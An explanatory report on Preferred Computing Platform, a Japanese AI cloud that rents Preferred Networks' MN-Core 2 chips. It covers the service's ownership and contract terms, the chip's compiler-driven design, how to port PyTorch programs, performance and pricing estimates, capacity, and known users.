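# Preferred Computing Platform: the Japanese AI cloud built on MN-Core 2 chips

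## What the service is and who runs it

Preferred Computing Platform (PFCP) is a Japanese cloud service for artificial intelligence (AI) work. Customers rent time on MN-Core 2, a chip designed by the Tokyo company Preferred Networks (PFN), instead of the Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI software runs on. PFN opened the service in October 2024. Preferred Computing Infrastructure (PFCI), a joint venture that PFN controls, now signs the contracts. No other cloud offers MN-Core chips, according to Preferred Networks' *Computing Infrastructure*, so the only alternative is to buy the hardware.

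The basic unit is the MN-Server 2, a server with eight MN-Core 2 boards. *Overview of Preferred Computing Platform (PFCP)*, part of Preferred Networks' user guide, describes two ways to use these servers. Customers can reserve whole servers, which PFN calls dedicated nodes, or, since April 2025, run jobs on shared nodes alongside other customers. Either way, they send their programs over the internet to a cluster that runs Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts packaged programs on whichever server has room and restarts them if they fail. PFCP's staff maintain the cluster, the storage and the monitoring tools. Someone who only wants to experiment can open a "workspace" in a web browser. In the guide's beginner's exercise, a workspace uses seven processor cores, 125 GiB of memory and one MN-Core 2 board.

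Customers who pay for a dedicated node cannot always use it. PFN sets aside the first Monday of each month for maintenance and upgrades Kubernetes every four months. During an upgrade, a customer with one dedicated node temporarily loses it, a customer with two or three loses one, and a customer with four or more loses up to a quarter. Jobs on the affected servers stop and lose any data they have not written to permanent storage. PFN also restarts faulty servers without warning. Such interruptions are not unusual for a cloud service, but they mean that a training job that runs for weeks has to save its progress often.

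### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models faster, or with less electricity, than the general-purpose processor (CPU) in an ordinary computer. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. GPUs, which Nvidia and others first sold for drawing computer graphics, are good at this and are the most common accelerators today. MN-Core has a narrower design than a GPU. The 日本時事新聞 news report *PFN、米MangoBoostとAI推論で基本合意 自社チップ「MN-Core L」とGPUの分散推論を検証* (2026) describes MN-Core as a semiconductor that concentrates on matrix operations.

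Accelerators are used mainly for training and inference. In training, a computer runs a model over a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the output is good enough. In inference, the finished model answers users' questions. Preferred Networks (PFN) told Japan's communications ministry in *AI時代における新しいインフラ投資への期待* (2026) that it sees an intermediate stage between the two, in which a company trains a general model further on data from its own field.

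Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, usually spread over many chips. Inference takes less, but a generative model has to read hundreds of gigabytes from memory for every unit of text or image it produces, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN Begins Development of Generative AI Processor MN-Core L1000* (2024). Memory speed then limits how fast the model runs, and even a chip with plenty of arithmetic units may be idle until data arrives.

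In its corporate factbook, Preferred Networks (2024) lists training, inference and scientific computing as uses for MN-Core 2, the chip behind PFCP, but labels the chip's generation "mainly for training". It is developing a separate line for generative inference, the MN-Core L series, due in 2027. A company that serves a chatbot to thousands of users from PFCP would therefore be using MN-Core 2 for work that the chip's designer expects a later chip to do better.

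Any such chip has to compete with Nvidia's GPUs on software as well as speed. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, in 2007, and programmers have been writing for it ever since. Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves. They work in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building models, which uses Nvidia's libraries underneath. Many add-on packages also use these libraries, and some contain routines that run only on Nvidia hardware. A rival chip can be cheap and fast and still be a bad buy if moving a program to it takes an engineer three months. Preferred Networks (PFN) addresses this problem with a software kit called MLSDK, which lets PyTorch programs run on MN-Core. PFN says its in-house systems still use GPUs alongside MN-Core.

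### Preferred Networks and its chips

PFN is an AI company that started developing chips because it needed them. Its founders, Toru Nishikawa and Daisuke Okanohara, met as students at the University of Tokyo. They started Preferred Infrastructure in 2006 and PFN in March 2014. Nishikawa ran PFN until November 2025, when he became chairman and Okanohara, the chief technology officer, became chief executive. The company has about 350 employees. The factbook lists Toyota, Fanuc, Hitachi, NTT and Mitsubishi Corporation among PFN's investors. On 31 August 2026, PFN entered a capital and business alliance with the engineering group Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Preferred Networks, *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結*, 2026).

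Besides chips, PFN sells a Japanese-language model called PLaMo, software that runs oil-refinery units, and, through its subsidiary Matlantis, a simulator for discovering new materials. All of these use a lot of computing. PFN began work on MN-Core in 2016 because, according to its factbook, it anticipated growing demand for AI semiconductors. It designed MN-Core with Kobe University. The other motive is electricity use, which PFN and its partners stress in their announcements. More computing uses more power and produces more heat, and they regard these as the main obstacle to further growth.

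The first-generation MN-Core chip was first used in 2020 in MN-3, PFN's own supercomputer. MN-3 topped the Green500 ranking of supercomputers by performance per watt in June 2020, June 2021 and November 2021. PFN still cites those wins in its PFCP announcements. They are good evidence that its engineers can build an efficient machine, but PFCP rents out the second-generation chip, MN-Core 2, which MN-3 did not use for those wins.

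### From in-house machine to public cloud

PFN ran MN-Core 2 in test operation from 2023. In an April 2024 advertisement, the company said it was still developing outside access and a cloud service (Preferred Networks, 2024), although the release notes in the user guide go back to that same month. In September 2024, it began selling MN-Server 2 and a desktop workstation for developers with one MN-Core 2 chip.

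The cloud service followed in October 2024, according to Preferred Networks' factbook and its December 2024 joint-venture announcement. The company's November 2024 announcement of its next chip mentions PFCP straight after the two September products without dating it, so readers could mistake all three for one launch. The first terms of service, *Preferred Computing Platform サービス利用規約*, are dated 17 September 2024, which is consistent with the company preparing them a few weeks before the service opened.

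### The joint venture

Two months after the opening, Preferred Networks' *PFN, Mitsubishi Corporation and IIJ to Establish Joint Venture Preferred Computing Infrastructure* (23 December 2024) announced that the three companies would set up PFCI in January 2025, with paid-in capital of 300 million yen (about 2 million US dollars at the time) and Yusuke Doi as chief executive. Each company's shareholding and role are as follows.

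| Partner | Share of PFCI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| PFN | 51% | Develops the MN-Core chips and gives technical support |
| Mitsubishi Corporation, a trading and investment group | 39% | Business strategy and marketing, through its network of companies |
| Internet Initiative Japan (IIJ), an internet and network provider | 10% | Expertise in maintaining and operating the equipment |

PFN keeps control of PFCI with a 51% stake. The partners planned to install PFCI's servers in NRT12, a data centre operated by MC Digital Realty, another company in the Mitsubishi Corporation group. PFCI was to begin business in early 2026. The copy of the announcement that IIJ (2024) released adds that the partners later hope to offer high-performance computing for complex modelling and simulation, and to help customers who want to build their own language models. In the Japanese text, which IIJ (2024)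 also published, the partners call MN-Core *kokusan* ("domestic" or "made in Japan"), while in the English text they call it only "low-power".

Preferred Computing Infrastructure (PFCI) took over sales roughly on schedule. Its current terms of service, *Preferred Computing Platform サービス利用規約*, date from 1 April 2026. Under them, PFCI accepts applications, signs the contract and collects the fees. They also name PFN as PFCI's parent company. The terms match PFN's earlier document almost word for word, so PFCI clearly worked from it. One of the few additions is a clause in which customers agree that PFCI may share information about them with PFN.

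Not all of PFN's descriptions of the service reflect this transfer. On an undated page of its website, Preferred Networks calls PFCP a service "built and operated by PFN" and does not mention PFCI. The July 2026 user guide describes PFCP as a cloud service "developed by Preferred Networks", which remains true whoever sells it. A new customer can expect to see PFCI's name on the contract and PFN's on the technical documents.

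PFCI's terms contain no transitional clause, so they do not settle whether customers who signed with PFN before April 2026 now have a contract with PFCI. In the user guide's exercises, customers connect to a cluster labelled SR1-01, a label PFN was already using in October 2024, before PFCI existed. At least part of the service therefore seems to run on PFN's original cluster. The terms do not mention NRT12, and the company would need to confirm whether it has added servers there.

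The platform is easily confused with a separate project, a liquid-cooled MN-Core installation at IIJ's data-centre campus in Shiroi. In March 2026, IIJ (2026) announced that it, PFN and the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology would start full operation of the installation in April. It is a research testbed with public funding, and PFCI is not among the participants.

### What the contract commits a customer to

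Under its terms, PFCI offers PFCP for use inside Japan, and every user must be a resident as defined by Japan's foreign-exchange and trade law. Letting a non-resident use the service counts as an export, which the terms forbid, so a Japanese manufacturer with a research laboratory in Germany could not give the engineers there accounts. Disputes go to the Tokyo District Court under Japanese law.

A contract runs for a year and renews automatically unless the customer gives notice. The customer may cancel after the first month, but Preferred Computing Infrastructure (PFCI) may then claim the fees for the rest of the year as a penalty. PFCI can close the standard service on three months' notice without owing compensation.

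PFCI does not promise any level of availability. If a monthly service is completely unusable for at least 24 hours, the customer does not pay for the full days lost. PFCI accepts no liability for lost data, and it limits any damages to what the customer paid over the previous year. It promises not to look at customers' data without permission, except where it must to run the service or to obey the law or a binding government order.

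Most of these clauses would be ordinary in another provider's contract, but they matter more here because there is no second supplier. When an Nvidia-based cloud closes, its customers can take their programs to a competitor with the same GPUs, but a customer who has adapted a program to MN-Core 2 would have to buy an MN-Server 2 or adapt the program back. Three months is a short time to do either.

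A buyer first needs to know whether their program runs on MN-Core 2 and how much rewriting it needs to run well. If it does run, the buyer needs to compare the cost, including engineers' time, with that of doing the same work on Nvidia hardware. The buyer then needs to check capacity, because a service that suits one team's experiments may have too few servers for a large training run. A government official who hopes that PFCP will give Japan its own computing power also needs to know where the chip is manufactured and where the service's CPUs, memory and network equipment come from. PFN designs the chip in Tokyo, but Japan's independence depends on these other sources too, and calling the service *kokusan* ("domestically produced") does not establish what they are.

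## Getting a workload to run on MN-Core 2

Before a PyTorch program can run on MN-Core 2, the compiler in MLSDK has to turn it into a complete list of instructions for the chip, including every movement of data. A GPU handles much of this in hardware while the program runs. MN-Core 2 has very little such hardware, so a program that the compiler compiles badly will run slowly or not at all.

### Why the compiler matters so much

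MN-Core 2 has 4,096 small processors, which PFN calls processing elements. Each has its own arithmetic units and a little memory, and every four share a larger unit that multiplies matrices. These groups of four combine into bigger blocks, and those into still bigger ones, forming a tree with the board's main memory (DRAM) at the root. A block can send different data to each of its members or the same data to all of them at once.

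In most processors, only a small part of the silicon does arithmetic. Much of the rest keeps the arithmetic units busy. Caches hold copies of data the program is likely to need again, and schedulers choose which instruction to run next. Preferred Networks' *MN-Core 2 White Paper* (2023) puts arithmetic units at 7.4% of MN-Core 2's transistors, against 1.7% for a GPU and about 1% for two CPUs. The company calculated these figures itself and does not name the other chips, so they are better as an illustration of the design than as proof of an advantage.

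PFN made room for the arithmetic by removing control hardware. The processing elements have no circuits for tracking their place in a program or decoding instructions. Instead, the server's CPU sends out a single stream of instructions, and all 4,096 elements carry out the same one at the same moment, so they never have to wait for one another. The design also has no data cache, according to Preferred Networks' (2024) presentation at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. Leaving out these circuits also saves electricity because fewer transistors switch without contributing to the result.

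The compiler has to do the missing hardware's work in advance, and Preferred Networks' *Technical Notes* describe the steps. The compiler first chooses the precision of each tensor, or table of numbers. It then decides whether to store the tensor in DRAM or in the processing elements' local memory, and how to spread it over the chip. In one example from the notes, which uses a tensor of 64 rows and 128 columns, each of the chip's eight largest blocks takes eight rows. The eight smaller blocks inside it hold identical copies of those rows, and each processing element holds 16 numbers. Finally, the compiler fixes the order of all calculations and transfers.

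Local memory is fast but small. A tensor can take up at most 2,048 64-bit words in an element's local memory, which is 16 KiB. Each element has two such memories, making 128 MiB for the whole chip. If a tensor is too big, the compiler cuts it into slices and processes them one after another. It may also have the chip recalculate an intermediate result, because that can be quicker than sending the result to DRAM and fetching it back.

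This planning only works if the program is predictable. The compiler must know the size of every tensor before the program starts. Preferred Networks also warns that programs may perform poorly if they do a lot of indexing, which means picking out data from scattered positions. The chip suits an image classifier that puts every picture through the same layers, but probably not a recommendation system that looks up a few rows in a huge table for each user. Programs that take different steps for different inputs are also awkward, because the elements cannot follow different instructions at the same time.

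### Speed, memory and power on paper

The table compares one MN-Core 2 with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, using each company's own specifications. Nvidia has since released faster GPUs. Speeds are theoretical peaks in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). Using fewer bits per number makes calculations faster but less precise, and most AI work needs 16 bits or fewer.

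| | MN-Core 2 | Nvidia H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 12 teraflops | 67 teraflops |
| 32-bit | 49 teraflops | 67 teraflops |
| Reduced 32-bit ("pseudo-single" or TF32) | 98 teraflops | 495 teraflops |
| 16-bit | 393 teraflops | 989 teraflops |
| Memory | About 16 GB (inferred, see below) | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | Not in the white paper | 3.35 TB per second |
| Power | 330 W (design value) | Up to 700 W |

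MN-Core 2 draws less than half the power of an H100, but its peak 16-bit speed is also less than half as high. That works out to about 1.2 teraflops per watt, compared with about 1.4 for the H100 and about 0.8 for Nvidia's older A100, which comes from the same 7-nanometre generation. MN-Core 2 therefore looks efficient for its age, but the H100 is made with a newer process. The H100 can also calculate with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles its speed, while the white paper lists no 8-bit mode for MN-Core 2's matrix units. Real programs on either chip will fall short of these peak figures, so someone who wants PFCP mainly to save electricity should ask how much energy a whole job uses.

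The white paper doesn't give the size of the board's DRAM, but it is probably about 16 GB, judging by a compiler log in Preferred Networks' *Migration Tutorial*. The spacing of the tensors in the log suggests that each memory address covers 32 bytes, which would put the highest address 15.7 GiB from the start. It is worth asking PFCI to confirm the size, because it determines which models fit. At 16 bits, a model needs two bytes for each parameter, so 8 billion parameters would fill a 16 GB board and leave no memory for anything else. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, more than all eight boards in a server would hold.

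Training takes more memory than inference. With Adam, a popular training method, a model commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so roughly a billion parameters would fill one board. A larger model has to be split across boards, which the migration tutorial does not cover.

Besides the eight boards, an MN-Server 2 has two Intel Xeon Platinum 8480+ processors, 1 TB of ordinary memory and 45 TB of storage. Two Nvidia network cards, each with two 100-gigabit ports, connect it to other servers. Preferred Networks calls a group of six servers an MN-Pod 2 and lists its peak 16-bit performance as 18.9 petaflops (thousands of teraflops).

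### Porting a PyTorch program

A user starts by filling in a web form to create a workspace. Preferred Networks advises attaching permanent storage at this point. The workspace in the guide's exercise has 125 GiB of memory, about an eighth of what a server has.

The command `gpfn3-smi list` then shows which boards the workspace can use. If it prints nothing, the system has not recognised a board, and Preferred Networks' *FAQ* advises checking that the form specified at least one. A program that hangs may have failed to lock the board for its own use. Another command resets the board, but this may destroy the work of any other program running on it.

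Next, the user puts the calculation meant for the chip into a Python function whose inputs and outputs are named tensors, compiles it with MLSDK, and calls the compiled version in place of the original. The white paper does this for ResNet50, an image-recognition model, by changing only a few lines. According to the tutorial, the user also has to register the model's parameters, and the values that the training method keeps between steps, with MLSDK. This step is easy to miss, and without it training can seem to go well while the saved model barely improves.

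CUDA code does not run on MN-Core 2. MLSDK converts PyTorch operations into ONNX, a standard format for describing neural networks, and then into instructions for MN-Core. It cannot convert handwritten CUDA routines, so the user has to replace them with ordinary PyTorch operations. MLSDK also works only with the modified build of PyTorch it includes, which may cause problems for add-on packages that need a particular version.

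Some ordinary PyTorch operations have no MN-Core version yet. Preferred Networks (PFN) is working on a way to add them. Until then, a customer whose model uses a missing operation has to rewrite that part of the model, leave it on the CPU or ask PFN for help. The FAQ doesn't cover this problem. A sensible early test is to compile the whole model at O0, the lowest of the five optimisation levels in PFN's *Advanced Features*. O0 puts successful compilation ahead of speed.

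Preferred Networks recommends porting inference before training and testing each in three steps. The user runs the original program, then MLSDK's converted version on a CPU, and finally the version for MN-Core 2. If the CPU run of the converted version already gives wrong results, the conversion is at fault; if results go wrong only on the chip, the problem is more likely to be in MN-Core's own operations. Developers can also do some of this work without a board by using MLSDK's emulator, which imitates the chip on a CPU but runs much more slowly.

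The compiled function accepts only inputs of the size the user specified beforehand. This often causes an error at the end of a training loop, when the last batch is smaller than the others. The usual remedy is to leave that batch out. A chatbot has to pad short prompts to a fixed length, which wastes some computation.

Compilation can take a long time. From level O2 up, the compiler spends longer testing versions of each operation and then searches for a good order by simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and keeps mostly those that help. PFN recommends O0 or O1 for a first check but gives no typical compile times. Users can save and reuse the results, so slow compilation is less of a problem for a company that runs one finished model for months than for a research team that alters its model every day. Compilation can also exhaust the workspace's ordinary memory, in which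 case the user has to run fewer compiler threads and wait longer.

A working program may still run slowly because the chip may be idle while the CPU rearranges incoming data to match the chip's memory layout. Preferred Networks suggests preparing the next batch while the chip works on the current one. Queuing too many tasks can exhaust a memory region that MLSDK uses, which stops the program with an error.

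The last step is to compare the output with that of a known good run. Small differences are normal because MN-Core carries out some operations differently. MLSDK also has a "mixed" setting that multiplies matrices in 16 bits even where the original program uses 32. Users can choose 32 bits instead, but that cuts the chip's peak speed to an eighth. PFN advises accepting a difference if the final accuracy is high enough, and its tutorial on recognising handwritten digits sets the threshold at 95%. A company working on medical images, for example, would need to set its own threshold before it starts.

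According to Preferred Networks, a program adapted for MLSDK can also run on Nvidia GPUs, where it generally uses less memory and runs faster than the original. A customer could move from PFCP back to GPUs with little rewriting, as long as they are still allowed to use MLSDK. It is still worth keeping the original PyTorch version.

### How mature the software is

MLSDK, PFN's software kit, is still at an early stage. PFN released version 0.2 in April 2025 and version 0.4 in February 2026. By convention, version numbers below 1.0 mean that programmers should expect changes, and PFN's manual for version 0.3, *How to Use MN-Core with MLSDK*, already has a section on backward compatibility. The functions for language models are in a part of MLSDK labelled "experimental".

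Progress has been slower for engineers and scientists who write in C or C++. PFN was already developing support for OpenACC and OpenCL, two standard ways of programming accelerators from those languages, when it published its November 2023 white paper. Nomura presented PFN's C/C++ kit at a workshop for application developers in March 2026 (*MN-Core HPCSDKのご紹介*), but the July 2026 user guide still marks the kit's documentation "coming soon". For now, PFCP is a realistic option mainly for PyTorch programs.

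The documentation has improved. In July 2026, PFN published an English user guide, translated by its own PLaMo software, with a warning about possible errors on each page. The same month, it released a version in Markdown, a plain-text format. Preferred Networks' *Markdown version of each page in the PFCP User Guide* (2026) recommends this version for feeding the guide to AI agents. Coding agents could shorten porting considerably, but PFN has not published any measurements of this.

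### How fast it runs in practice

The Green500 wins are a poor guide to MN-Core 2. PFN raised the efficiency of its MN-3 supercomputer, which uses the first MN-Core, from 21.1 gigaflops (billions of calculations per second) per watt in June 2020 to 39.4 in November 2021. The Green500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic, where MN-Core 2's theoretical peak is only 37.2 gigaflops per watt, lower than MN-3's measured result. PFN gave up 64-bit performance and improved 16-bit efficiency, which matters more for AI. Nomura puts the 16-bit gain at about 19%, from 1,000 to 1,192 gigaflops per watt. Preferred Networks' *PFN Unveils Deep Learning Accelerator MN-Core 2* (2022) had announced a 33% gain without naming a precision.

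The most relevant speed claim is about Matlantis, the materials simulator PFN developed with the oil company ENEOS. Matlantis uses a neural network to predict how atoms behave, which is much faster than a conventional physical simulation. In September 2026, PFN announced plans to run Matlantis on MN-Core 2 by the end of the year. It reported up to four times the speed of a GPU for calculations on crystals of battery materials, according to 日本時事新聞.

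"Up to" means that four times is the best result, and the newspaper's summary gives neither the typical result nor the GPU model. Beating an A100 by that much would mean far less than beating one of Nvidia's 2026 chips. PFN also knows the chip and the simulator from the inside, an advantage that outside customers porting their own programs will not have. The gap may also narrow. The trade magazine Design Solutions reports that Matlantis is working with Nvidia to speed up its software on GPUs and plans to include its main model in that work.

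PFN has published a language-model demonstration but no speeds. Preferred Networks' *Example* runs TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. Language models first process the whole prompt and then generate the answer piece by piece. In each of the two set-ups PFN documents, MN-Core 2 does one of these stages and the CPU does the other. The sample program pads the prompt to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), generates up to 64 more, and checks that they match the output of the ordinary PyTorch version. They match in PFN's sample output.

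That shows that the chip can produce correct text, but the program is not built for speed. After each token, it copies the model's record of the conversation back to the CPU. An optional check compares the scores used to choose each token, allowing differences of up to 1.0 on MN-Core 2, against 0.005 when the converted model runs on a CPU. Such differences could change the wording of an answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. A company that wants to run a chatbot would have to do a good deal of engineering before it could compare costs with a GPU.

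No independent speed test of MN-Core 2 appears to be public. ServeTheHome's *Preferred Networks MN-Core 2 for HPC and AI* (2024) covers PFN's Hot Chips talk but includes no testing. According to the article, the new chip has more memory bandwidth but less computing performance than its predecessor. The use cases section of PFN's *Gallery*, a list of sample programs, is empty.

A buyer will therefore have to time their own program, and the first result may be discouraging. In PFN's migration tutorial, a small digit-recognition model reached 1.69% of the chip's peak speed, or 1.82% with a better scheduling option. The model is far too small to keep 4,096 processing elements busy, and PFN expects much better results from realistic programs.

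## What it costs, how much there is and who uses it

PFCP has no public price list, so customers cannot work out what a program would cost to run there, even if they have timed it on MN-Core 2. To get a quote, they have to use the contact link on Preferred Networks' PFCP web page or approach PFCI. According to the user guide, dedicated nodes have a fixed monthly rate, and customers pay for shared nodes according to use.

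### Dedicated and shared nodes

A dedicated node has the same monthly fee whether its eight boards are busy or idle, so it suits steady work. A customer with only one dedicated node can't use it during PFN's regular upgrades, so a company that serves users around the clock needs at least two, even if one could handle all the traffic. PFN announces the details of maintenance two weeks ahead. It replaces a faulty dedicated server if restarting doesn't fix the problem.

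On shared nodes, customers can rent single boards. Each board comes with up to seven processor cores, 125 GiB of memory and 80 GiB of temporary storage. Since May 2025, shared nodes have had two priority classes. Jobs in the "shared-standard" class keep their boards, while the system may stop "shared-best-effort" jobs to make room for standard ones. Best-effort jobs therefore need to save their progress often. The guide doesn't mention a discount for them.

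Preferred Networks warns that shared nodes are limited, and it gives each organisation a quota for each class. Up to a quarter of the shared nodes go offline during an upgrade. Customers can't yet see how busy the nodes are, but the company plans to show this.

Shared nodes are also less secure, because programs from different organisations run on the same operating-system kernel and a flaw in it could let one customer reach another's data. PFN reduces this risk by denying administrator rights on the server to any program that breaks out of its container, but it recommends dedicated nodes for stronger isolation. A manufacturer with confidential designs might have to rent a whole server for a job that needs only one board.

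Storage is another item to include in a quote. Every organisation starts with 256 GiB and has to ask PFN's support team for more. The starting speed is 32 megabytes per second, which PFN does not guarantee. Reading the full 256 GiB at that speed takes about 2.4 hours, so a training job that rereads a large dataset many times would leave the boards idle unless the customer first copies the data to the server's own disks or gets a faster connection.

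A company with several teams may also have trouble dividing the bill among them. PFCP lets users label jobs and storage with a "cost tag", but this feature is still in preview, and as of July 2026 PFN had not yet added a way to total usage by tag.

### What the hardware costs

Preferred Networks' *AI Chips* lists an MN-Server 2 at 20 million yen before tax, or about 133,000 dollars at 150 yen to the dollar, the rate used throughout this section. The MN-Core 2 Devkit, a desktop workstation with one board, costs 2 million yen. For another 500,000 yen, PFN delivers it, installs it and sets it up, but only in Japan. These prices have not changed since August 2024, when they appeared in Preferred Networks' *MN Server 2 MN-Core 2 Devkit ハードウェアカタログ* (2024).

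The Devkit is a fairly cheap way to find out whether a program works before signing a year's contract for a dedicated node. It has an Intel Core i5 processor and 64 GB of memory, and runs on a normal Japanese wall socket. The server needs a 200-volt supply and can draw up to 4,200 watts. Both have a one-year warranty. Owners have to do more of the work themselves than PFCP users do, beginning with installing the operating system. Preferred Networks' *MN-Core 2 Devkit MN-Server 2 インストール・運用マニュアル* (2026) starts with downloading Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and copying it to a USB stick.

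The server's price also gives a rough idea of what PFCP might charge. If a company buys one and runs it at full load for four years, with electricity at 25 yen per kilowatt-hour, hardware and power cost about 24 million yen, or 85 yen (0.56 dollars) per board per hour. If the boards are busy only a quarter of the time, the figure rises to about 300 yen (2 dollars) per hour of use. This estimate leaves out cooling, repairs, floor space and staff.

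PFCI may get its servers from PFN for less than the list price. But it also has to pay for those other items, and for the hours when nobody rents a board. So its price is likely to be well above 85 yen per board-hour, though how far above is a guess.

### When MN-Core 2 is cheaper than a GPU

The cost of a job is the price per hour multiplied by the number of hours. If MN-Core 2 finishes a job three times as fast as a GPU, it can cost up to three times as much per hour and still be no more expensive. In general, it is cheaper when

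price of MN-Core 2 ÷ price of GPU < speed of MN-Core 2 ÷ speed of GPU.

In June 2026, the US cloud company Akamai listed one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a recent GPU with 96 GB of memory, at 2.50 dollars an hour. The table shows the highest price at which MN-Core 2 would match it. The monthly columns are for a dedicated node with eight boards over 730 hours. The table's figures are illustrative and are not PFCP prices.

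| Speed of one board compared with the GPU | Break-even price per board-hour | Break-even price per server-month, always busy | Break-even price per server-month, busy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times | $10.00 | $58,400 | $29,200 |
| Equal | $2.50 | $14,600 | $7,300 |
| Half | $1.25 | $7,300 | $3,650 |

The fourfold speedup is PFN's best result for its materials simulator, measured against an unnamed GPU, so a customer should not count on it. The last column matters because a dedicated node costs the same when its boards are idle, whereas an Akamai customer can delete the machine and stop paying. If the two chips are equally fast and the server is busy half the time, PFCP would have to charge less than 7,300 dollars a month to be cheaper than Akamai.

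The table's figures also apply only to jobs that fit on one board. MN-Core 2 probably has about 16 GB of memory, so a model that needs 60 GB would fit on the Nvidia card but take at least four MN-Core 2 boards. If the four boards together ran as fast as the GPU, the break-even price would fall to about 63 cents per board-hour. That is close to the estimate above for hardware and electricity alone, so PFCP is unlikely to be cheaper for large models. It has a better chance with small models that keep the chip busy.

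The length of commitment can also change which service is cheaper. Akamai bills by the hour, while PFCI's contract runs for a year, and a customer who cancels early may owe the remaining fees. A four-month project on a dedicated node could therefore cost three times the fees for those four months.

Porting a program costs extra. Suppose it takes an engineer three months, at a cost of 3 million yen (20,000 dollars). If a board costs the same per hour as the GPU but is twice as fast, the customer saves 1.25 dollars for every hour the job would have taken on the GPU, and recovers the cost of porting after 16,000 such hours. That would take about 12 weeks for a company that keeps eight GPUs busy, but nearly two years for a company with only one, which may well have changed the model by then.

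A Japanese buyer would do better to use a local price quote in this calculation. NTTPC Communications has rented out the same Nvidia GPU model since 1 August 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *NTTPC、NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwellを搭載した「GPUクラウド for フィジカルAI」を提供* (2026). It aims the service at developers of robots and other AI-controlled machines.

### How much capacity there is

Neither PFN nor PFCI appears to have published the number of servers in PFCP or a growth target. When PFN first announced a cloud service in December 2022, it planned to share its MN-3 supercomputer with partners from spring 2023 and to add equipment and users after that, but it gave no figures for the expansion. The release notes in the user guide mention "clusters" but name only one, SR1-01. The NRT12 data centre, which PFCI's founders chose for its servers, may hold more clusters by now.

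PFCI's partners gave it 300 million yen in starting capital. At the list price, that would buy 15 servers, with 120 boards in total, if the company spent the money on nothing else. Their combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would be about 47 petaflops. This estimate covers only what the starting capital could buy, and PFCI can also borrow, lease servers or use those PFN already had.

The largest MN-Core 2 installation with a published size is a research testbed that PFN runs with IIJ and the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), which PFCP customers can't rent. In September 2025 it had 32 servers with 256 boards and a peak of about 101 petaflops. ABCI 3.0, a public AI cloud run by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs and a peak of about 6,200 petaflops, roughly 60 times as much. PFCP is a small service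 even by Japanese standards, unless it is far bigger than anything PFN has described.

This may not matter for a team that needs one or two servers, but a company planning a large training run would need a written commitment on how many dedicated nodes it can have and when. It should also test the software for running one job across several servers. PFCP introduced a tool for this, ParallelJob, in November 2025. It starts all parts of a job together and repeats the whole job if one fails. Preferred Networks still labels it experimental, and it supports only Open MPI, an established system for passing messages between computers.

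Some customers will want GPUs alongside MN-Core 2, for the parts of a program that don't port well. An example in the user guide limits a customer's use of both Nvidia GPUs and MN-Core 2 boards, which suggests that the platform's software can manage both. But the only shared nodes the guide lists are MN-Server 2, so a customer would have to ask whether PFCI rents out GPUs at all. Preferred Networks has its own GPU cluster, which it listed next to PFCP in an April 2026 presentation at the finance ministry's research institute.

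### PFN and its subsidiaries

The users PFN has named are mostly PFN itself and companies in its group. Its published examples for the first-generation MN-Core are software that builds 3D models from photographs, image recognition for a mobile robot called Kachaka, and the Matlantis materials simulator, all products of PFN or its subsidiaries.

Matlantis is also the clearest example of a PFCP user. According to Preferred Networks, it has used MN-Core 2 experimentally through the cloud service, and the chip was faster than GPUs at simulating systems with few atoms. This result doesn't show that the chip would also be faster for the large structures some chemists want to simulate.

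PFN promised Matlantis a regular supply of MN-Core 2 computing by the end of 2026. 日本時事新聞's *PFN、米MangoBoostとAI推論で基本合意* (2026) still described this as a plan on 20 November, so the supply had apparently not begun by then. If it goes ahead, the chip will do regular commercial work for Matlantis's customers, which is better evidence for the chip than an experiment. It is weaker evidence that outsiders will choose PFCP, because Daisuke Okanohara is chief executive of both PFN and Matlantis.

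It could also affect capacity. If Matlantis uses the same servers as PFCP's other customers, fewer boards may be available to those customers. PFN has not explained how it would divide the boards.

### The research testbed

The testbed with IIJ and JAIST is a research project on cooling and running large numbers of AI chips. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a Japanese government agency, selected it for funding in 2023. Testing began in July 2025 with 30 servers at IIJ's data centre in Matsue, in western Japan, and two at JAIST's campus in Ishikawa, according to *PFN, IIJ and JAIST Start Pilot Testing Liquid-Cooled High-Density AI Servers* (Preferred Networks, 2025).

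Liquid removes heat better than air, so operators can pack chips more closely. PFN previously cooled its servers with air and wants to learn to use liquid before its next chips arrive. IIJ is working on the problems of plumbing and leaks in buildings designed for air cooling. JAIST and PFN are studying how to coordinate the cooling equipment with the computers' workload.

The partners planned to start running real AI workloads in April 2026, when an upgraded system was due to open in a purpose-built module at IIJ's Shiroi campus. IIJ designed the module so that cooling and other equipment would use about 20% as much electricity as the computers over a year, and about 10% when the outside air is cool enough to do most of the cooling. These design figures depend more on the building than on the chip. IIJ intends to offer the design to other companies that build AI data centres, so GPU operators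 could make similar savings.

The partners hope the project will lead to a large commercial AI computing service based on Japanese technology. The project has put MN-Core 2 servers to use outside PFN's own premises, but with public money and PFN as a partner, so it provides little evidence about whether a company would pay the full price.

### Outside customers and partners

No outside company appears to have been named as a paying PFCP customer. There may well be some that haven't been named, since businesses often keep their suppliers private and PFCI has sold the service only since April 2026. But buyers have no public account of an independent team porting a program, running it for months and comparing the bills. Before signing for a year, a buyer would be sensible to ask PFCI for a reference from a customer with a similar workload.

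In July 2026, PFN started the MN-Core Partner Programme to build a wider network of companies and other organisations that install, use or sell its chips. According to 日本時事新聞, members get benefits such as early access to product information. One member is MangoBoost, a company in Bellevue, Washington, that makes networking, storage and inference software for AI data centres.

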